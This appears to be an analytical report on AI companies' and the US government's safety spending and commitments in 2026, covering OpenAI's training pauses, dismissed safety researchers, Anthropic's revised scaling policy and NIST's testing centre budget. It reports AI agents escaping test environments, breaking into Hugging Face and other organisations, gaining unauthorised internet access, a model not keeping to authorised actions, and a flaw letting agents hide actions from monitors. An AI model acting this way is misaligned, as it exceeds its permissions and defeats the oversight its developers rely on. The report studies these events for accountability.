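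The reorganisation can't have saved much money, because nobody appears to have lost a job. Engadget and The Next Web reported that OpenAI called it streamlining before the share sale. If so, the benefit was probably a simpler company to show investors. Microsoft's argument for moving its ethics specialists into product teams also applies here, as does the drawback that such specialists may answer to managers who want to release the model.

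OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, and its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, have also left. These departures are weak evidence of a turn against safety, because twelve executives left OpenAI during the year, including several who ran commercial operations. Still, a team loses experience when its leaders change often. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February and led Preparedness for only about five months. He now works on the implications of AI systems that build better AI systems, so OpenAI still has at least one senior person working on a danger that lies mostly in the future.

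### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an independent group that tests AI models and had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents that summer. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

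The three then wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, saying they had followed the company's working norms and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also denied being the source for an article in The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor. They acknowledged that Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, and said she had told an executive about it.

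OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, which doesn't specify what the three researchers did.

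Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both could be partly true, because a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential material and enforce it most strictly against employees whose outside contacts have become inconvenient.

Balesni's explanation comes closest to describing a self-interested retreat from safety. He wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If models that are harder to monitor were cheaper or more capable, researchers who objected to them would stand in the way of profit. But no public evidence connects the dismissals to a profit motive or to the share sale.

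Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. This has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI chose METR as one of four outside groups to assess its models from inside the company. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the groups' access appears much more restricted than Altman had promised.

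The dismissals could reduce safety work even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Wang argued that remaining staff would conclude that they could be dismissed too if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders. Employees who believe this will report fewer problems, and budget and headcount figures would not show that loss.

### The pauses of July and August

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents in one of its tests had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, it shut down a service that its training relied on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI disclosed the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)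 on 18 August, when its largest planned training run was still on hold.

By then, OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, it announced that Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

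OpenAI moved Astra work into more secure research systems, giving safety research priority in the move. It restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had also delayed parts of Astra's release.

OpenAI therefore followed its framework in August, when doing so was costly. The framework set a condition that OpenAI could test for and a consequence that began at once, so the company had less room to postpone than it had with its promise of a fifth of its compute. But OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached the threshold and, about three weeks later, that the safeguards were good enough. It also plans to revise the framework, which could make a future pause more or less likely.

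OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a total. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), outside experts estimate that the compute used to investigate the July attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is at most 0.15% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

The new monitoring will probably be a larger and more lasting expense. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to stop the activity if they can't. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it covers. Unlike the promised fifth, this spending rises automatically as OpenAI runs its models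 more, but it goes towards supervising current models instead of researching superintelligence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the restrictions changed the company's use of chips. In the week after 7 August, the allocation to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips beforehand, and that total use fell by about 2%.

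OpenAI's chips stayed in use during the August restrictions, so the company mainly lost time on Astra. This made the restrictions less expensive, but it also limited how much they slowed OpenAI. Researchers could use the chips to improve other models, and some of what they learned may have helped Astra later.

The earlier pause was probably more expensive. Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July while teams rebuilt their systems, though OpenAI has not said by how much. Most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures, so it was a direct investment in safety.

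OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the same quarter as these pauses, but it came from models that OpenAI had already released, so the pauses may still have cost the company money. A delay in training reduces sales months later, if at all, and by then its effect is hard to separate from that of a rival's better product.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite the summer's repairs, there was another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped running its frontier models internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The September pause was a little shorter than the summer one but covered more of the company's work.

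During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that the company now bars internet access during frontier training. OpenAI could have made a smaller repair and restarted sooner if it had wanted only to reassure the public.

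METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, also found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

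Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

This step may prove the most expensive of all, because OpenAI has not announced when it will end. The cost is the revenue that GPT-6.1 would have earned beyond what customers already pay for GPT-6 Astra, which cannot be estimated from public information. The decision was harder because OpenAI was beginning to ask private investors for $30 billion, and a stronger model on the market would have helped its case. But investors would not have welcomed another escape, this time by a model that millions of customers were using.

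| Step | Duration | What prompted it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face | Sharp fall in training compute |
| Largest planned run on hold | Until 28 August | The attack and early signs of Astra's abilities | Delay to future versions of Astra |
| Restrictions on Astra | From 7 August | OpenAI's own tests | 59.2% fewer chips for Astra in a week, mostly moved to other models |
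| Pause for the most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Research model's internet access | Not disclosed |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | No announced end | OpenAI's own tests | Lost sales, amount unknown |

### Whether safety lost ground

Critics see the team changes and dismissals as proof that OpenAI was putting growth first. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he blamed a culture that values growth and fast development over safety. OpenAI can still contest these accusations in court. Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, described its priorities in much the same way to the Financial Times.

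The strongest evidence against this view is that OpenAI restricted Astra, paused its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team. Somebody at OpenAI could therefore still stop valuable work. In August, The Next Web proposed judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it, and OpenAI announced the September pause itself.

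OpenAI says it made the changes to move safety work closer to the research, and this fits the agreed facts about Preparedness well. It doesn't explain the dismissals, because the people dismissed already worked closely with researchers and outside experts. It is also unclear whether Jain and the subject leaders can overrule executives who want to release a product, since OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decisions in August and September.

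Much of the new spending is easier to explain as a response to public incidents. Before July, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model could use tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that closely watching agents' records is a basic part of monitoring them. OpenAI said its August safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack in particular. But it began to shut systems down when it discovered the break-in, so the attack at least determined when it acted.

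The decisions about Astra and GPT-6.1 fit this explanation less well, because OpenAI made each in response to its own test results. But after July, another serious incident could have led to lawsuits, stricter regulation and more difficulty finding investors. Caution had therefore become more valuable to OpenAI itself, and a company that cared only about its finances might have made the same choices.

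OpenAI's research on dangers that have not yet caused an incident would be a better test of its priorities, but little public information about it is available. In September, OpenAI published detailed figures on how its researchers use AI agents, including the median researcher's daily use of more than $600 worth of computing, but none on the share of its compute or staff devoted to safety.

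## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

OpenAI restricted work on Astra under a rule it had written in advance. In September 2023, Anthropic had published a policy built on such rules, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, while its revenue was growing very fast, it withdrew that promise for most situations.

### The 2023 promise

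In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out to prevent catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) specifies the safeguards needed for a model with a given degree of capability.

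Anthropic classified its 2023 models as ASL-2. They could give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could release the model only if leading experts had tried to get dangerous help from it and failed.

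Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards were missing, the company would pause training and investigate. If the warning was a false alarm, it could resume once it had written better tests. Otherwise it had to wait for the safeguards, and if the model had already passed the next level, executives would decide whether to delete it.

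Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Customers would still have access to existing models during a pause, so revenue would not stop at once. But the company would lose the sales that a newer model might have brought, and more customers would leave as rivals improved.

Like the rule that OpenAI followed with Astra, this promise had a trigger and an immediate consequence. Its weakness was that Anthropic left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above to be written later. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had too easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, though he held Anthropic responsible for that. But it was more than an impression, since Anthropic's own *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement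 for the British government, described the "commitment to pause" as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

### How the exception for rivals grew

The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments. One example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Competition from ordinary commercial rivals did not qualify. A footnote ruled out lowering a model's safety level because competitors' models were just as dangerous.

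In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the duty to pause, but an exception in a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

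In May 2025, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time and, in the same month, made the standard they had to meet easier. According to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026), the only people its security had not been required to stop were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The change extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Two reasons have been given for it, and both may be sound. Anthropic said that few employees were capable of stealing a model, so they added little to the risk. Karnofsky adds a more practical reason, that stopping technically skilled staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

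### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk low are now mostly recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In February, that term meant a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

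| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show strong safety | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor is close and less careful | No promised delay |

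The last row follows from the other two and describes the race that people worry about most. Even in the first situation, the duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic decides whether it still has that lead.

The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under the 2025 footnote, the company had to pause unless a competitor was going ahead without adequate protection. Under version 3.0, the first duty applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. Such evidence will be rare because developers keep their unreleased models secret.

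In return, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. By April 2026, it had met two goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Launching them was a modest achievement, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

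Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous Anthropic's models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. They cover some models that the company uses only internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, and its board must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

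These reports could expose a bad decision, but they don't require Anthropic to change it. The old policy required the company to reach a set level of safety before going further. Under the new one, the chief executive and one other official can usually accept a risk if they explain why.

### Later changes to the policy

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. After readers questioned the removal of the promise to pause, the company added that it remained free to stop work in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders would find it nearly impossible to prove that Anthropic had not considered a pause.

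The definition of a highly capable model matters more, because it determines when the remaining duties apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible main cause. In July, Anthropic clarified that a large contribution from AI does not meet this second test if the overall pace of progress stays the same.

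If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research brought it back to normal, AI would account for half of all progress and the second test would still not be met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not a sign of it. This is defensible, but it also postpones the point at which the company would be obliged to delay.

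Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, gained the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

The new policy's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but it considered it likely and was preparing for it.

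In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that a single company might be unable to build the later safeguards. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the security ready by then without pausing or nearly pausing, perhaps for several years.

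A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but Anthropic doubts that it would, because the evidence of danger is too unclear. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing does not show that they are dangerous. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to help settle the question, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Karnofsky expected that a company stopping on such evidence would appear to be raising a false alarm.

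The point about security is the most convincing part of this case. A company that promised to wait for protection nobody knows how to build could have to leave the business, and few companies would keep such a promise. The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is weaker. In Gan's model of the race, one developer's restraint still lowers the risk, though by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. A lone pause would make the world more dangerous only if the loss of Anthropic's research and influence outweighed that reduction. It might, but every developer can believe that it is more careful than the others and makes them safer by staying in the race.

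The case also doesn't explain why Anthropic needed such a large change. The 2025 footnote already let it continue if a rival went ahead without safeguards. It could also have capped the promised pause at, for example, six months, which would have limited its losses. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company had to use the exception, and conceded that this would not obviously have been a mistake. He decided against it because staff would have had two conflicting plans to follow, and because using the exception at the last moment might have taught other developers that they could drop such promises when inconvenient. That danger is real, but other developers could learn the same thing from Anthropic dropping the promise early.

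### Whether the old promise was a real constraint

A stronger version of Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic abandoned a commitment is that a promise which lapses under competition was never a constraint, because competition is what tempts a company to take risks. If Anthropic would pause only when no rival could benefit, it had committed to very little.

In 2025, Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect without proof that its models had crossed the threshold, because it could no longer rule that out. The safeguards included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make a model harder to steal. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and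 a public target made it hard for them to refuse. In 2025, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. Version 3.0 of the policy keeps the protections but gives no such estimate.

Karnofsky also provides the best evidence that people at Anthropic took the promise to pause seriously. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. Staff would not have felt this pressure if they had expected the company to ignore the rule. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements, however.

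He argues that this pressure is a reason for the rewrite, because people assess risks more honestly when the answer doesn't threaten the business. The argument has some merit, and the problem affects any safety rule that a company applies to itself. A company could remove the consequence, or it could keep the consequence and let someone outside the company make the assessment, which would protect both the honesty of the answer and the promise. In February 2026, however, Anthropic knew of no well-established organisation or procedure for such reviews, and it was still running pilots.

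The criticism is therefore right about the expensive commitment to pause, but not about the rest of the promise. The policy changed Anthropic's behaviour when the required safeguards were achievable at what the company called "reasonable costs". Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's account mentions a case in which the old rule stopped a training run. Anthropic rewrote the rule before the rule could require a pause lasting years.

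### Whether money explains the change

In February 2026, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $14 billion and rising fast, and the company was not short of cash. It could have afforded a months-long pause more easily than in 2023, when it promised to arrange its finances for one. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contains that financial promise.

Growth had made a pause more expensive in another way. By the third quarter, Anthropic's run rate was about $68 billion, nearly five times the February figure. Nobody can say how much of that increase a pause would have prevented, because some customers would have kept using the models already on sale. But if a pause had prevented even a quarter of it, Anthropic would have lost $13.5 billion a year, almost as much as its entire run rate in February. The large contracts for computing power in its October prospectus would make a long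 pause harder still, though they aren't evidence of what the company owed in February.

Rivalry fits the facts much better. Anthropic itself gives this explanation, and the new duty to delay depends on whether competitors are close. Karnofsky wrote that some companies not far behind would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He also said he wanted the greatest reduction in risk "per unit of business pain", because safety rules that burden companies heavily and achieve little turn people against safety work. Commercial cost was therefore part of the reasoning, although he did not present profit as the goal.

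There are other explanations, and each probably contributed. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, and he described it mainly as a way to fix design faults. The political climate in the United States had also turned against regulation, which removed the backing Anthropic had hoped for at the higher levels.

Even so, the rewrite was a retreat from a clear promise to one that is cheaper and less binding. It came when the thresholds with expensive requirements were in sight. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the level of an entry-level AI researcher, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Reaching that level would have required a written safety case but not a pause, while the next threshold required security against state hackers. Karnofsky wanted to act before the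 last possible moment, which he thought could come relatively soon. He seems to believe sincerely in the new plan, which also suited the company.

### The limits on military use

In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different commitment. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, but would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors.

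The contract was small. Even if Anthropic had received the full amount in one year, it would have been about 1.4% of the February run rate. The label was a much larger threat, and Anthropic told a court that the label could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the label. But in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a separate law, which left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts while the case continued. Neither ruling decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

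The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a serious loss to keep a commitment. It held to its limits after the threat was explicit, and a competitor willing to accept the department's terms could have taken over the work. The refusal may have brought benefits, since it was popular with some customers and could help the company recruit. But Anthropic could not have known in February that these benefits would make up for the loss.

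### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer, after disclosing in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered riskier. It moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

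The company has not said how much any of this cost. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, a generous assumption, the transfer would cost $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of the third-quarter run rate. Some of that is not safety investment, because customers also pay for a reliable service. The company probably lost more by taking the engineers off their other work and delaying training. Halting the evaluations also has a drawback for safety, because developers use such tests to learn what their models can do.

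The remaining duties to delay don't cover incidents like these, so Anthropic appears to have paused at its own discretion. This supports its claim that it can pause without a promise to do so. But the pause was short and partial, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, had its own reasons to avoid another break-in, especially shortly before it sold shares. The pause is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if the danger were uncertain, the delay long and a rival close behind.

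### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

| Commitment or step | Visibility | Cost to Anthropic | Value if rivals don't follow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause until safeguards are ready | High | Possibly years of delay | Disputed | Dropped in most situations |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Fairly high | "Reasonable", by its own account | High for its own models | Kept, with a narrower security standard |
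| Limits on military use | Very high | A contract of up to $200 million and perhaps billions in other sales | Partial | Kept under pressure |
| Pauses and staff moves in 2026 | Low until announced | Several weeks' delay to some training, and about 150 engineers | High for its own systems | Carried out without a prior promise |

The promise to pause was one of the best-known things about Anthropic, so visibility doesn't explain the pattern. Cost explains more of it, but the company kept its limits on military use at the risk of losing billions. Unlike those limits, the promise to pause had no upper limit on its cost, and its benefit depended heavily on what rivals did. Refusing to let an army use Claude for surveillance at least keeps Claude out of that work, whatever competitors do, but if Anthropic stops training a dangerous model, someone else may build a similar one a few months later.

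On this evidence, Anthropic's commitments are most reliable when they concern harm from its own systems and it can estimate in advance what it would lose by keeping them, and least reliable when keeping them would mean falling behind for an unknown length of time. Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down together fits this pattern, since Anthropic would lose much less of its position in a shared slowdown.

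## The United States: a testing centre inside a shrinking agency

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume. A government testing centre can provide a second opinion that depends on a public budget rather than a developer's sales. The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. The Biden administration founded the centre in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Its budget documents from 2026 still use the name CAISI.

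### The dismissals planned in February 2025

The institute's first job was to write guidelines for safe AI and evaluate the security of new models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to work with it, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025).

On 19 February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15%. The plan targeted employees on probation, usually those in their first year of a federal job. The AI Safety Institute could have lost more than half its staff, because it was so new that most of them were on probation. The plan also threatened the NIST office that gave subsidies to chip manufacturers. Cuts based on length of service fall hardest on new units, whatever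 they do, and nearly all government work on AI safety was new.

The number of staff who left the institute is not publicly known. The February reports described a plan, and later accounts mention departures without counting them. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks before the reports that she was leaving. The institute still had staff after the departures, and NIST announced that it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026.

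The dismissals would not have saved much at the institute itself. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, called the savings trivial. Even closing the testing centre, at its later budget of about $10 million, would have saved less than 1% of what NIST received in 2025.

### New names and a narrower focus

In May 2025, the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June omitted "safety". The announcement said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. A week before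 the announcement, Lutnick had promised better voluntary testing and no regulation, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is fair as far as testing goes, since the centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their models. According to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Its other listed tasks include comparing American models with foreign ones, searching rivals' models for hidden backdoors, and protecting American companies from foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. This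 last task doesn't lower the risk from AI systems, so spending on it is not safety investment.

The second renaming changed much less. In September 2026, Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and an executive order directed agencies to do the same in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre's mission statement now refers to "commercial SI systems" instead of commercial AI systems.

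### A larger share of a smaller budget

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) sets out NIST's finances. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and each fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| NIST | 2025, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, president's request | 2027, House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
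| Programmes for manufacturers | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

NIST's total funding is a poor guide to funding for its laboratory programmes, which include CAISI. The total rose by 60% in 2026, but almost all of the increase went to outside projects that members of Congress had chosen, and funding for the laboratory programmes fell by 1.5%. For 2027, the president asked Congress to cut these programmes by 13.6%. The House bill would cut them by 14%, although its total for NIST is about 50% larger than the president's.

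Within that smaller laboratory budget, the request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, increasing its share from 1.3% to 3.8%. Funding for all other laboratory programmes combined would fall 15.8%, from $832.9 million to $701.2 million.

NIST also plans to protect quantum technology, biotechnology, communications, cybersecurity and measurement services, so the cuts would be concentrated on the remaining programmes. If the protected programmes accounted for half of the $832.9 million and kept all their money, the other half would have to shrink by about 32%.

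Even if CAISI's budget is protected, the centre still depends on the rest of NIST. It develops its guidelines with other parts of NIST and shares their buildings and administrative offices. In June 2025, NIST listed acting heads for its finance, legal, facilities and safety offices, its standards coordination office and its communications laboratory (NIST, 2025). If the offices that support CAISI are short of staff, it may struggle to hire new experts quickly even when it has the money.

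An agency under pressure can also protect a budget line without doing much more work. NIST could move AI researchers it already employs to CAISI and pay them from the larger budget. CAISI's spending would rise, but the government would have no more people testing AI. Microsoft's count of responsible-AI staff grew partly in this way. There is no evidence that NIST plans to do this, but comparing CAISI's budget with NIST's total number of AI researchers would reveal it.

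### A floor for NIST's AI work and a ceiling for CAISI

The 2026 spending law provides weaker protection. Its accompanying statement sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

Congress guaranteed a minimum for NIST's AI work in general but none for CAISI, the testing centre. NIST could spend $55 million on AI and give CAISI only $2 million of it without breaching either limit, but spending $50 million on AI would breach that minimum even if CAISI received the full $10 million. Supporters can easily miss the difference. In April 2026, ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, wrote to Congress that it had "allocated" $10 million to CAISI, and asked for more money without naming a sum.

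The 2026 law also requires agencies to give 45 days' notice of layoffs and to get the appropriations committees' approval before reducing or redirecting money for the programmes listed in the accompanying statement. The notice would give Congress time to object if the administration again planned dismissals like those of February 2025. These rules make the $55 million close to ring-fenced funding, which may be spent only on a named purpose. They help CAISI less because "up to $10 million" sets no minimum for the committees to enforce.

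NIST's 2026 figure for CAISI, $11.0 million, is slightly above the ceiling. The centre may receive some money from NIST's general research budget, or the two figures may count different costs. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with the $28 million in the request.

### Congress and the 2027 budget

A president's budget request is a proposal, and Congress had ignored most of the previous one. For 2026, the administration asked for $707.2 million for the laboratory programmes, 17.5% less than the year before, according to Gates and Szakal. Congress provided $843.9 million. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* found the same pattern across the science agencies, and both parties supported the final bill by wide margins. Because Congress rejected most of the proposed cut last time, the House's 2027 bill is a worse sign for NIST's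 laboratories than the request.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill, released in mid-November 2026, proposes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole. The committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives that total but does not list CAISI separately. The committee's chair had not announced when members would debate the bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

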